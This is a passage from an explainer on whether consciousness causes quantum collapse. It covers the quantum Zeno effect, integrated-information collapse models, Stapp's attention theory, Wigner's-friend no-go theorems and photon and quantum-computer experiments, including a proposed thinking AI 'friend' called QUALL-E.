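To see how it works, take a sleeper whose brain would wake up over the next minute if left alone, and simplify the brain to two states, |asleep⟩ and |awake⟩. The Schrödinger equation doesn't allow a jump from one to the other. The brain has to pass through superpositions

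cos θ|asleep⟩ + sin θ|awake⟩

with θ rising steadily from 0° to 90°. Without interruptions, the sleeper is certain to be awake at the end of the minute.

Now let something check on her *n* times at equal intervals. Between checks θ grows by 90°/*n*, so the first check finds her awake with probability sin²(90°/*n*). If it doesn't, she collapses back to |asleep⟩ and θ starts again from zero. For small angles, the sine is nearly equal to the angle in radians, which makes the probability about (π/2*n*)², or 2.47/*n*². With *n* checks, the chance that she ever leaves the sleeping state is therefore about

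*n* × 2.47/*n*² = 2.47/*n*

The exact figure is 22 per cent for 10 checks, 2.4 per cent for 100, 0.25 per cent for 1,000 and zero for continuous checking. Under the strict ban, nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

Because the quantum chance of waking depends on the square of the time between checks, halving that interval cuts the chance in each interval to a quarter. There are then twice as many intervals, so the total chance falls by about half. If a random noise woke the sleeper with a fixed chance per second, halving the interval would only halve the chance in each one, and the total would stay the same.

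Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, credit Alan Turing with first describing the effect, and note that a 1990 experiment demonstrated a weaker version, in which measurement slows a system without freezing it. Most physicists no longer think the effect is a paradox. One of the usual reasons, given in *The Minimal Modal Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2014), is that a real measurement takes time, so nothing can measure a system continuously. This reason doesn't solve the problem here, because the ban applies at every instant without any apparatus.

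### Unstable superpositions

Chalmers and McQueen therefore give up the ban. In their model, superpositions of conscious states can occur, but they are unstable. They borrow the mechanism from the physicist Philip Pearle's theory of continuous spontaneous localisation, or CSL, in which matter in a superposition of places gradually settles into one of them. This happens very fast for large objects and hardly at all for single particles. (In Penrose's theory, the curvature of spacetime is what resists superposition.)

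Pearle compared the process to a gambling game. For the ammonia molecule, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, two gamblers would start with $36 and $64. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the other a dollar until one has all the money. Because the game is fair, the first gambler still ends up with $36 on average, so she must win the full $100 in 36 per cent of games. In CSL the squared weights fluctuate in the same way until one reaches 1, which is how the theory reproduces the Born rule.

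The general equation for the state ψ is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ(A − ⟨A⟩)dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)²dt]ψ

The first term is ordinary Schrödinger evolution. A is the quantity whose superpositions collapse, and ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the current state. dW is a tiny random push that serves as the coin, and the constant λ sets the rate of collapse. Averaged over many runs, the interference between a state with A = *a* and a state with A = *b* decays at the rate (λ/2)(*a* − *b*)². Wigner's 1982 equation also had this form, but he had no law for a single run, which this equation provides.

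The sleeper can now wake up if λ is small enough for the Schrödinger term to carry her through the intermediate superpositions. But λ must also be large enough that people don't spend long periods in a superposition of reading "UP" and reading "DOWN".

The change also gives consciousness repeated small chances to appear in the early universe, which the strict ban had ruled out.

### Integrated information

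The equation still needs a physical quantity A that matches consciousness. As a trial, Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. They chose it because it is one of the few mathematically precise theories of consciousness, but they don't claim it is correct.

In IIT, a system contains information to the extent that its present state narrows down its past and future states. Its integrated information, Φ (phi), is how much of this information we lose if we cut the system into parts and consider them separately. Tononi's example is a digital camera with a million light sensors. It can register 2^1,000,000 patterns, but each sensor works independently, so cutting the camera into separate sensors loses no information.

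Chalmers and McQueen's simplest example of a system with a Φ above zero is a pair of switches, X and Y, that swap states at every step. If X is on now, Y will be on next, and vice versa. Cutting the connection destroys this predictability, and they calculate that Φ = 1. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of anything it contains or is part of, so an isolated pair of such switches would be very slightly conscious. Some approximations to Φ track how conscious people are, but nobody can calculate Φ itself for a brain.

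Φ measures only the amount of consciousness, and Chalmers and McQueen argue that this isn't enough. If someone in a dark room looks at a screen in a superposition of green and blue, she enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. There is no reason to think these experiences differ in Φ, and if they don't, *a* − *b* is zero and the superposition never collapses.

They therefore use another part of IIT, the Q-shape, which is meant to capture the structure of an experience. Suppose the switches are in the state 10, with X on and Y off. If we keep X as it is and set Y at random, the next state is 01 or 11, with equal probability. If we start from 00 instead, the same procedure gives 00 or 10. A Q-shape is essentially a list of such probabilities for every part of the system, forwards and backwards in time, with each part weighted by its own integrated information. The states 10 and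 00 have the same Φ but different Q-shapes.

In the full model, each component of the Q-shape has its own term in the collapse equation. The collapse rate depends on the distance between two Q-shapes, which is roughly how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A superposition of two very different experiences should therefore collapse faster than a superposition of two similar ones.

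### Tests on quantum computers

The model has one adjustable number, λ, and leaves much more freedom in the choice of a theory of consciousness. Once both are fixed, it predicts that an isolated system in a superposition of different Q-shapes will lose its interference. A quantum computer that contains such systems should therefore fail in a way that ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't predict. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) lists searches for anomalous outputs from quantum computers among the possible tests of a link between consciousness and quantum theory.

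Even the pair of switches could be used to test the model. In 2016 experimenters built a quantum Fredkin gate, in which one bit controls whether two others swap. The results indicated that when the control bit is in a superposition, the other two enter a superposition of having swapped and not having swapped. This doesn't count against the model, because signals pass through the gate only once, and without feedback Φ appears to be zero. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that trapped ions could supply the feedback.

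If interference then survived, that would refute the combination of standard IIT with fast collapse. Chalmers and McQueen seem to expect this, since they write that it would be "foolhardy" to bet against larger and larger superpositions. A defender could respond by raising the Φ required for consciousness, switching to another theory of consciousness, or lowering λ. The first two responses are reasonable, because IIT was only a trial. But if λ is so low that people are often in lasting superpositions of different experiences, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the model to Everett's theory.

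The most direct experiment would look for interference between two conscious states of an isolated human being, which Chalmers and McQueen admit is far-fetched. Even if the interference were missing, a physical property that always accompanies consciousness might have caused the collapse, and they concede that no experiment could distinguish the two explanations. They prefer to attribute collapse to consciousness, partly because consciousness would then have effects in the physical world. But the Born rule fixes the probabilities of the outcomes, so consciousness wouldn't make intelligent behaviour any more likely than another trigger for collapse would.

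### Keeping track of differences between experiences

McQueen has since found a problem with the model. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023, revised March 2026), McQueen, Durham and Müller examine what is needed for collapse rates to correspond to differences in experience.

They start with the four states of the switches. The states 00 and 11 differ in both switches, as do 01 and 10, while every other pair differs in only one. The distances between the Q-shapes follow the same pattern, as if the four experiences were the corners of a square, with 00 opposite 11 and 01 opposite 10.

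Suppose that a single quantity A governs the collapse. Each state then has one value of A, a point on a line, and the collapse rate depends only on the distance between two points. If 00 is at zero, 01 and 10 must be equally far from it. They can't share a point, because they are different experiences, so they must be at *s* and −*s*. But 11 must also be at a distance *s* from both of them, which puts it at zero with 00. A superposition of 00 and 11 would then never collapse, even though they differ as much as any two experiences of this system, so no choice of values for A works.

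Two quantities, one for each switch, are enough for this system, because two numbers can specify the corners of a square. But a law of nature has to cover every system, and the general method requires a separate quantity for each independent component of the Q-shape. The method requires 27 quantities for the two switches, or 99 if we treat them as quantum systems, and 385 for three units with three settings each. In the latest version of IIT, an experience also includes relations between its parts, and one network of five units has more than 13,000 such relations.

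This makes the model much harder to test but doesn't refute it, because the model had a large set of collapse quantities from the start. To distinguish collapse from ordinary decoherence, an experimenter needs a predicted rate, and calculating one is probably infeasible for any system complex enough to show the effect.

The prediction for the switches also depends on the version of IIT. In the latest version, the switches have the same experience in all four states, so a superposition of those states shouldn't collapse. It isn't even clear which devices count as a pair of switches. McQueen and colleagues describe two photons travelling through a pair of crossed optical cables whose ends loop back to the beginning. If the units are the photons, each keeps its polarisation and Φ is zero. If the units are the two places the photons pass through, the places swap states and the cables are slightly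 conscious. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, on the principle that the description with more Φ is the right one. Many readers will take the example as a reason to doubt IIT.

### Okon and Sebastián's single measure

In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2018) developed an earlier suggestion by Chalmers and McQueen and used Φ itself as the collapse quantity A. In their model, only states with a definite value of Φ are conscious, and superpositions of different values collapse. They stress that a materialist can accept the model because Φ is a physical property.

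*Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (2014), by Kremnizer and Ranchin, had already used integrated information (Φ) differently, to set the rate at which objects collapse into definite positions. Okon and Sebastián object that Φ, like any other quantum property, can't always have a definite value, and without one the rate isn't defined.

They leave open their model's free parameters, λ and the exact quantum definition of Φ. They think the values of λ that work for standard CSL would also work here. That needs an argument, because λ multiplies a quantity based on position or mass in standard CSL and on Φ in their model, so we can infer little about a suitable value in one from a suitable value in the other.

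A lasting superposition of two states with very different values of Φ would refute the model. The Fredkin gate with added feedback would be a suitable test, since the switches would be in a superposition of being connected (Φ = 1) and disconnected (Φ = 0). A superposition of 10 and 00 would not test the model, because both states have the same Φ.

The main objection is the case of the green and blue screen. Okon and Sebastián answer that seeing green and seeing blue will almost never have exactly the same Φ, because each result leaves different traces in the surroundings, and these affect the observer's brain in many small ways. McQueen and colleagues also grant that exact equality is doubtful for humans. But a tiny difference helps little, because the collapse rate is proportional to the square of the difference. If the two values of Φ differ by one part in a million, the superposition collapses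 a trillion times more slowly than a superposition of that Φ with zero. A value of λ large enough to compensate might bring back the Zeno problem for waking up.

Okon and Sebastián also raise another difficulty. Besides a superposition of two perceptions, quantum theory allows a single definite perception of a superposed pointer. An observer in that state has a definite Φ, so nothing in the model makes her or the pointer collapse. Standard CSL avoids the problem because the pointer collapses by itself. Okon and Sebastián argue instead that a brain able to perceive pointers in either way would switch between the two at random and learn nothing reliable, so natural selection favoured brains that perceive definite positions. This may be right, but the model then needs a biological hypothesis to explain the definite world we see.

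Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, consider whether a suitable A exists. Being a table is a physical property in the everyday sense, but tables can be made of so many different things that there may be no quantum quantity that all tables, and only tables, share. The same could be true of consciousness if, as Chalmers has argued, silicon chips could replace neurons without changing a person's experience.

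### What a superposed experience would be like

To avoid the Zeno effect, both models allow a conscious being to be in a superposition of experiences, which Wigner called absurd. If this can happen briefly, his friend argument no longer shows that collapse is necessary, and the models need other support. *Shan Gao, Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, in the BJPS Review of Books, calls this the biggest obstacle for any such model.

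Chalmers and McQueen are most inclined to say that a superposition of experiences is an experience of an unfamiliar kind that we can't notice or report. It differs from double vision, because someone with double vision reports seeing two objects, whereas someone in a superposition of seeing an object in two places would report seeing it in one. Okon and Sebastián similarly separate having an experience from noticing it, and argue that these superpositions end too soon for us to notice them. That is possible, but it means that introspection can't provide evidence for or against them.

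Chalmers and McQueen mention one way to keep every experience definite, though they haven't worked it out in detail. When a person's brain enters a superposition, one definite experience could occur immediately, selected at random, and this experience could collapse the brain's superposition a little later. Until then, the person's experience would be definite while their brain was still in a superposition.

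### Stapp and the effort of attention

The American physicist Henry Stapp, who began developing his theory well before these models, uses the Zeno effect to explain how the mind controls the body. In *Physicalism versus quantum mechanics* (2008), he describes a "template for action", a pattern of brain activity that tends to cause an action if it lasts long enough. Someone who means to raise her arm in effect keeps checking whether the template for raising it is present in her brain. Each check brings about a collapse, von Neumann's process 1, and rapid checks keep the template in place, just as frequent checks kept the sleeper asleep. By the formula above, checking ten times as often cuts the chance of losing the template to about a tenth.

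Quantum mechanics doesn't connect the rate of questioning with effort, so Stapp postulated a connection in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*. He thought it fitted the psychology of William James, who held that the effort of attention was the essence of will. In *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology*, Stapp and his co-authors write that the effect can override "very strong mechanical forces" in the brain.

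Stapp gives no formula for how much a given effort speeds up the questions. Chalmers and McQueen point out that he also treats the choice of question as a basic process with no further explanation, whereas in their model the same quantities always collapse.

Stapp's theory predicts that mental effort changes the statistics of brain activity, so that a pattern lasts longer than it would if nobody were asking questions. The theory would be wrong if ordinary brain dynamics fully accounted for how long such patterns last, but nobody can calculate what those dynamics predict for a human brain. Observing that attention sustains brain activity isn't evidence for the theory, because conventional neuroscience predicts that too. Tests on quantum computers have little bearing on it, because they don't involve mental effort.

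Critics have concentrated on decoherence. If random disturbances from the surroundings knock the brain out of the template, the chance of this in a short interval is proportional to the interval, not its square, so asking more often makes no difference. Stapp replied in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* that his effect doesn't rely on interference, so decoherence can't destroy it. *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014) reports simulations of a model brain with and without decoherence, and concludes that his theory doesn't plausibly overcome decoherence.

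The author had argued earlier that if minds could produce the effect despite decoherence, they could also influence nearby measuring devices. Stapp accepted the proof of the theorem behind this argument but denied that it applied to his theory. He objected that the theorem dealt with the polarisation of a single photon, which is much too simple to represent a brain, and that it left out collapse.

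*On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (2014) argues that Stapp's theory is circular as an account of how mind affects matter, but that a modification could repair it. The theory does seem circular. The Zeno effect would explain how rapid questioning holds a brain pattern in place, but Stapp assumes that the mind can speed up the questioning, which is already a way of acting on the brain.

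## Theorems and photon experiments based on Wigner's friend

Wigner accepted that in practice nobody could check whether his friend had been in a superposition. Since 1985 physicists have worked out what such a check would involve and have proved theorems about what its results would mean. They have also run small versions of it, using photons or a few quantum bits as the friend.

### Undoing an observation

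In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of the thought experiment that ends in a measurement. A friend in a perfectly isolated room measures the ammonia molecule, which starts as 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩. Unitary evolution is reversible, so an experimenter with complete control of the room could in principle run the friend's observation backwards. Her instrument and memory would return to "ready", and the molecule to its original superposition. A measurement would then give "+" 98 per cent of the time. If her observation had collapsed the state, the reversal would return a molecule that was definitely up or definitely down, and the measurement would give "+" only 50 per cent of the time.

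The reversal also erases what she saw. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, note that she couldn't even be aware of the reversal, because that would conflict with the rule against faster-than-light signals. So if the experiment gives 98 per cent, we can't ask her afterwards whether she saw anything definite.

Deutsch's solution was to let her send out a message first. She reports that she has seen one definite result, but not which one. The state is then

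(0.6|up⟩|sees "UP"⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|sees "DOWN"⟩)|"I see one definite result"⟩

The message is the same in both parts of the superposition, so it is not entangled with the result, and taking it out of the room doesn't disturb the interference. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, conclude that we can't dismiss the conflict between Wigner's description and his friend's as Wigner's ignorance of what happened in the room. But the message doesn't prove that only one experience occurred, because, as Everett's account implies, a friend in the superposition is certain to send it.

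### Four people who reason about each other

In 2018 Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner used two such rooms to derive a contradiction. In a simplified version, Charlie is in one room and Debbie in the other, while Alice and Bob stand outside and can do anything to the rooms that quantum mechanics allows.

Charlie measures a "quantum coin" that gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads he sends Debbie an ammonia molecule in the state |down⟩, and after tails he sends one in the state |+⟩. Debbie measures whether it is up or down. If nothing collapses, the state of the two rooms is

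(|heads⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|up⟩)/√3

where each label now includes the person who saw that result. Alice then does a joint "+ or −" test on Charlie's room, in which "−" stands for (|heads⟩ − |tails⟩)/√2, and Bob does the corresponding test on Debbie's.

Suppose Alice gets "−". The two parts of the state that contain |down⟩ then cancel, so she is certain that Debbie saw "up". Debbie was then certain that Charlie's coin gave tails, because |up⟩ occurs only with |tails⟩. Charlie saw tails and sent |+⟩, so he was certain that Bob would get "+". Alice therefore concludes that Bob gets "+". But the Born rule, applied to the whole state, gives a probability of 1/12 that she and Bob both get "−".

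Frauchiger and Renner's argument needs three assumptions:

- People may be certain of anything to which quantum theory gives probability 1, even when the system includes other people.
- They may adopt one another's conclusions.
- Every measurement has a single result.

At least one of these assumptions must be false. Wigner in 1961 would have rejected the first, because on his view Charlie's awareness of the coin destroys the interference that Alice relies on. Everett's followers reject the assumption that a measurement has a single result.

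Cavalcanti and Wiseman (2021), in *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality*, point out that one of these assumptions is about quantum theory. The contradiction is therefore a result about the theory, and someone who expects quantum mechanics to fail when applied to people can ignore it. The Local Friendliness theorem rests on assumptions that don't refer to quantum mechanics.

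### The Local Friendliness theorem

It is modeled on a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. Two experimenters far apart each measure one of a pair of particles. Bell showed that if they choose their measurements freely and a common cause in the past explains every correlation between their results, those correlations cannot exceed a certain limit. Many experiments have confirmed that entangled particles exceed it. One popular response is to accept that distant results are correlated without requiring a common cause to explain why.

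In 2017 Časlav Brukner imagined a version of Bell's experiment with a Wigner's friend at each end. He argued that in this setup quantum mechanics conflicts with the existence of facts that hold for all observers. Critics objected that he had assumed values even for measurements that nobody made in a given run. *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* (Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that uses only results somebody observes.

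Charlie and Debbie, each in a sealed laboratory, measure one particle of an entangled pair. Alice, outside Charlie's laboratory, then chooses at random either to open the door and take Charlie's result as her own, or to undo his measurement and measure the particle in a different way. Bob has the same options with Debbie. Alice and Bob are so far apart that light can't carry word of one's choice to the other in time to affect the other's result.

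The proof has three assumptions, which Bong and colleagues together call Local Friendliness:

- **Absoluteness of observed events.** An observed result is a single fact, and not a fact relative to one person or one branch of the world. In every run, Charlie's result has one value, even if Alice later erases all trace of it.
- **No superdeterminism.** Alice's and Bob's choices are not correlated with what Charlie and Debbie have already seen.
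- **Locality.** Alice's choice makes no difference to the probabilities of Bob's results, or the reverse, even if we take Charlie's and Debbie's results into account.

One friend is enough to derive a limit, so leave Debbie out. Call Alice's result A₁ if she asks Charlie, and A₂ if she undoes his observation and measures the particle herself. Bob's two possible measurements give B₁ or B₂. Every result is +1 or −1, and ⟨A₁B₁⟩ is the average of the two results multiplied together: 1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. Local Friendliness implies

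⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2

To see why, consider only the runs in which Charlie saw +1. Because events are absolute, these runs exist even when Alice erases his result. Because there is no superdeterminism, they make up the same fraction of all runs whatever Alice and Bob choose to measure. In these runs, let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be Bob's average results for his two measurements, and let *a* be Alice's average for A₂. By locality, none of these averages depends on what the other person chose. Since A₁ is always +1 here, the first two terms add up to *b*₁ + *b*₂.

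The other two terms are limited because results with different averages can't always agree. ⟨A₂B₁⟩ can be at most 1 − |*a* − *b*₁|, and −⟨A₂B₂⟩ can be at most 1 − |*a* + *b*₂|. Whatever *a* is, their sum is at most 2 − |*b*₁ + *b*₂|, so all four terms add up to at most 2. The same reasoning works for the runs in which Charlie saw −1.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger total. For two electrons in a suitable entangled state, the average product of their spin results is the cosine of the angle between the directions of measurement. If Charlie measures at 0°, Alice measures at 90° after undoing his observation, and Bob chooses between 45° and −45°, then the first three averages are each 0.71 and the last is −0.71. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a total of 2.83.

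That figure assumes that Alice can undo Charlie's observation. If the observation collapsed the pair, reversing it would not restore the entanglement. Her results at 90° would not correlate with Bob's, and the total would be 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, well within the limit.

When Alice and Bob have only two choices each, the limit has the same form as one of Bell's. With three choices each, the two theorems set different limits. Bong and colleagues worked out all 932 inequalities that Local Friendliness implies for three choices. For one of them, which is not among Bell's, the limit is 6 and quantum mechanics allows up to 7.345. Local Friendliness permits some correlations that Bell's assumptions forbid, so violating its limits would be a more serious result than violating Bell's. Giving up common causes would not explain the violation, because the proof doesn't assume them.

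Many-worlds theories, QBism and relational quantum mechanics drop the assumption of absolute events. In relational quantum mechanics, facts hold only relative to a particular system. Bohm's theory drops the assumption of locality. Theories in which collapse is a physical event can keep all three assumptions and predict that Alice will never see 2.83 with a real observer in the laboratory.

Wigner's 1961 proposal is one of those theories, so the theorem doesn't refute it. If anything, the theorem gives a new reason to take collapse seriously, because the alternatives are strange. Zwirn (2025), in *Are events absolute?*, concludes instead that we should probably stop regarding events as absolute. That follows only if the theorem's other assumptions hold and if observers obey unitary evolution, which Wigner denied.

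### Photons as friends

Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues published the first experiment in 2019, using six photons. Two were an entangled pair. Each friend was another photon, which recorded the polarisation (the direction in which light vibrates) of one photon in the pair. The remaining two photons signalled that the recording had worked. The experiment tested Brukner's inequality, which has a limit of 2, and gave a value of about 2.42, five standard deviations above the limit. But as Bong and colleagues point out, the inequality can be derived without mentioning the friends' observations, so we don't learn much about them from its violation.

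In their own experiment, Bong and colleagues used only two photons at a time. On each side, a crystal sent the photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation. The path played the role of the friend because it recorded the polarisation. To read the friend's record, the experimenters inserted a mirror that revealed which path the photon had taken. To undo the observation, they left the mirror out and let a second crystal bring the paths back together, which erased the record. They then measured the polarisation in another way.

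Three choices on each side make nine combinations, and they typically recorded about 91,000 photon pairs for each. They adjusted their photon source to repeat this for six quantum states, from weakly to strongly entangled. The most weakly entangled state broke none of the limits. At intermediate strengths, the photons broke one of Bell's limits but none of those for Local Friendliness, which confirmed that the two sets of limits differ. The two most strongly entangled states also broke the limit of 6.

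The experiment had some of the same loopholes as early tests of Bell's theorem. The two sides were too close together, the detectors missed many photons, and the experimenters didn't choose the settings afresh for each pair. Better equipment could fix all three problems.

A photon's path is not an observer, and Bong and colleagues describe their work only as a proof of principle. The result is almost irrelevant to the thesis that consciousness causes collapse, because Wigner accepted superpositions of anything as simple as an atom. He would have predicted the same results for a photon as any other physicist.

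### Larger friends

Zeng and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with larger and larger friends, and have begun doing so on quantum computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are two-state systems like the ammonia molecule. They rate a friend by its "branch factor", which is roughly how many more elementary operations it takes to make the friend's two records interfere than to tell them apart.

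Suppose a friend consists of *n* qubits that are all 0 if the result was "up" and all 1 if it was "down". Reading one qubit is enough to distinguish the records, but making them interfere requires flipping all *n*, so the branch factor is *n* − 1. A single-photon friend therefore has a branch factor of 0. Zeng and colleagues report breaking a Local Friendliness limit with friends whose branch factors were as high as 16, which by this formula means 17 qubits.

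Errors make it difficult to use larger friends, because a violation might come from runs in which the computer failed to prepare the intended friend. Zeng and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the friend's state must match the intended one with a fidelity of about 94 per cent for the result to count. They think each tenfold cut in the error rate could allow a friend about ten times as large.

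If violations continued up to human scale, that would be evidence against Local Friendliness. If they stopped at some branch factor, it might be because systems above that size collapse, which would give physicists an experimental definition of an observer.

A high branch factor makes a record hard to undo, which matters if size or irreversibility causes collapse. But it has no obvious connection with experience, since seventeen qubits that agree with one another just store the same bit seventeen times. Zeng and colleagues list consciousness and thought among the other properties an experimenter could try to scale up, but nobody knows how to measure consciousness, and scaling up thought needs a much more sophisticated friend.

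### A friend that thinks

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, propose using a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer, which they call QUALL-E, as the friend. Nobody could isolate a human being well enough to undo an observation, but a quantum computer's operations are reversible by design. QUALL-E would learn the result of a measurement on a qubit and form a thought about it. Alice would then either ask what it saw or run the computation backwards.

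The mathematics is the same as before, but Wiseman and colleagues replace the assumption about observed events with assumptions about thoughts. They prove that the following six statements can't all be true:

1. **Local agency.** A suitably random choice is uncorrelated with any relevant event that it could not have influenced by a signal at or below the speed of light. This covers both locality and the absence of superdeterminism.
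2. **Physicalism.** Every thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time.
3. **Ego absolutism.** "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", and not real only for me or in one branch of the world. Each reader is supposed to apply this to herself.
4. **Friendliness.** If someone shows in open-ended conversation that they are at least as capable of thought as I am, they have thoughts, and the thoughts they communicate are as real as mine.
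5. **Human-level artificial intelligence** is possible on a digital computer.
6. **Universal quantum computing** is possible on a large enough scale and at sufficient speed.

Friendliness revives Wigner's complaint that denying a friend's consciousness is close to solipsism. Sceptics would have to reject Friendliness as a general principle to dismiss an inconvenient experiment on the grounds that the friend wasn't a proper observer.

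Wiseman and colleagues discuss six approaches to quantum theory, each of which conflicts with at least one of the statements. Someone who holds that thinking causes collapse denies that a quantum computer can work as designed while running a thinking program. Penrose, who believes that human understanding is non-computable, denies that such a program could exist. People who hold that quantum theory needs no interpretation don't question any of the six statements, so the theorem rules out their view.

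Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects that the theorem must also assume that the number of thinkers stays the same throughout the experiment. Between the measurement and its reversal, the computer might contain two thinkers, one for each result, in which case there would be no single thought for the theorem to describe. Kent argues that this could happen naturally even in versions of quantum theory with only one world.

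The machine would also have to be enormous. Zeng and colleagues report an estimate by Wiseman and colleagues that it would need about 10¹⁹ logical qubits (qubits protected against errors) and a sequence of 10¹⁴ operations. An ordinary computer constantly discards information it no longer needs, but QUALL-E's computer would have to keep enough to run every step backwards. No signal may pass between Alice and Bob while QUALL-E is thinking, so they would need to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon, according to a NASA study, *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024).

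According to that study, which Rieffel worked on, both the computer and the artificial intelligence appear technically feasible within decades. The original proposal, from 2022, cited GPT-3 as an early example of the kind of program required. Text-based programs have improved a great deal since then, so the quantum computer now looks much harder to build than the program. In October 2026, Del Santo and Gisin still placed the experiment "in the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. They also doubted that everyone would accept such a program as an observer.

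### If the friend interferes, and if it doesn't

Deutsch's single room is enough to test the consciousness-collapse thesis by checking whether a thought has collapsed a quantum state. Bob and the Moon are there to challenge the idea of absolute events, and this test doesn't need them. QUALL-E would measure the ammonia molecule and send out its message that it had seen one definite result. Alice would then undo the measurement and make a "+" measurement on the molecule. They would repeat the whole procedure many times.

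If "+" succeeded 98 per cent of the time, QUALL-E's thought would not have collapsed anything. Anyone who accepted QUALL-E as conscious would have to give up the thesis. A defender could answer that QUALL-E thinks but has no experiences. Wiseman and colleagues leave room for this answer, because they deliberately wrote about thoughts to avoid disputes over consciousness. Kent argues that their reasons for believing that a friend's thoughts are real hold only if the thoughts are conscious.

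The defender could have a principled reason for this answer. Under integrated information theory, for example, QUALL-E might count as unconscious however well it converses. But the defender would have to say so before the experiment, and explain why Wigner was right to trust his friend's report if we shouldn't trust QUALL-E's.

A success rate of 50 per cent would be harder to interpret. A single particle that escaped from the computer with a record of the result would destroy the interference, and so would an accumulation of small errors. Collapse might also depend on size or on gravity. Alice could narrow this down by running a second program on the same computer that stores the result and uses as many qubits and operations as QUALL-E but doesn't think. If that program gave 98 per cent and QUALL-E gave 50, noise, size and weight would be poor explanations, and something about the thinking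 program would have to be responsible. It could still be a physical feature of the computation and not the experience itself, and Chalmers and McQueen concede that no experiment could exclude this possibility.

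## Experiments with human observers

A thinking program on a quantum computer is still a long way off, and nobody can undo what a human has seen. Some researchers think that experiments with ordinary detectors have already settled whether consciousness causes collapse. Others have tested people to see whether one person can tell that another has looked, or whether paying attention to a beam of light changes it.

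### Detectors that nobody is watching

If a detector records which slit each particle passes through, the interference bands disappear, whether or not anyone reads the record. In some experiments the bands vanished even though only a single atom or photon stored the path, so their disappearance does not by itself show that a detector collapsed the state without a mind. Yu and Nikolić argue otherwise in *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)*, reasoning that if collapse requires consciousness, the bands should survive whenever nobody is aware of the path.

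The argument fails because entanglement with the detector removes the bands without any collapse, just as entanglement with the pointer hides the ammonia molecule's interference. A defender of the consciousness-collapse thesis can say that the particle and the detector stay entangled until someone reads the printout the next morning, when her awareness collapses all three together. She finds a definite record and no bands, as she would if the detector had collapsed the state overnight.

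Yu and Nikolić base their proposal on an experiment that Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues published in 2000. A crystal behind a double slit turns each laser photon into an entangled pair. One photon goes to a movable detector, which scans for interference bands. Its partner reaches one of two other detectors about eight billionths of a second later. The first detector shows no bands if the partner's route reveals which slit the laser photon went through. It also shows none if a beam splitter mixes the two routes, making it impossible to learn which slit it was. In this second case, bands appear only when the experimenters sort the first detector's photons by which detector registered the partner.

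De Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, explain why. Apart from a common factor, the two sorted patterns are

cos²(βx) and sin²(βx)

where x is the position of the detector and β depends on the geometry. The peaks of one pattern fill the gaps in the other, and they add up to 1 everywhere. So missing bands don't show that a collapse has occurred.

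Knight (2020), in *Quantum Mechanics May Need Consciousness*, shows how strange the world would be if a later choice about the partner photons affected what the first detector recorded. An experimenter could store the partner photons for a year and plan to insert the beam splitter only if the Red Sox won the 2021 World Series. The experimenter could then learn from the first detector, a year in advance, whether the Red Sox would win.

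A real test has to recombine the observer's own alternative states. De Barros and Oas consider a cockroach, which they assume for the sake of argument is conscious. An experimenter trains it to move its left antenna when a photon enters its left eye, and its right antenna when a photon enters its right eye. A machine then emits a new photon from one of two outlets, depending on which antenna moved. If the original photon is in a superposition of going to both eyes and nothing collapses, the new photon can be in a superposition too. If the cockroach's awareness causes a collapse, the new photon is in a mixture instead.

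But the superposition shows up only if the cockroach and the machine return exactly to their starting states. Otherwise the new photon remains entangled with them and looks like a mixture in either case. De Barros and Oas estimate that about 10²⁰ atoms take part in the cockroach's perception and response, and a living body constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings. They conclude that the thesis is unfalsifiable. Their conclusion seems right in practice for living observers, but it doesn't apply to the quantum computers that Chalmers and McQueen have in mind, which need not be alive or warm.

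### Can anyone tell that a count has already been seen?

Abner Shimony, who had criticised the thesis in 1963, later tested it with Hall, Kim and McElroy. *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977) describes their experiment. Two displays counted the decays of a radioactive source, the second after a short delay. One observer either looked at the first display or did not. Another watched the second display and tried to tell whether the first observer had already seen the count. If he could tell, the first observer could have sent him messages by choosing whether to look.

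*Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function* (Bierman, 2003) reports that the second observer was right exactly 50 per cent of the time, as he would be by guessing, so no message got through. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, which determines how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Shimony and his colleagues concluded that the result throws doubt on the idea that an observer's mind causes collapse.

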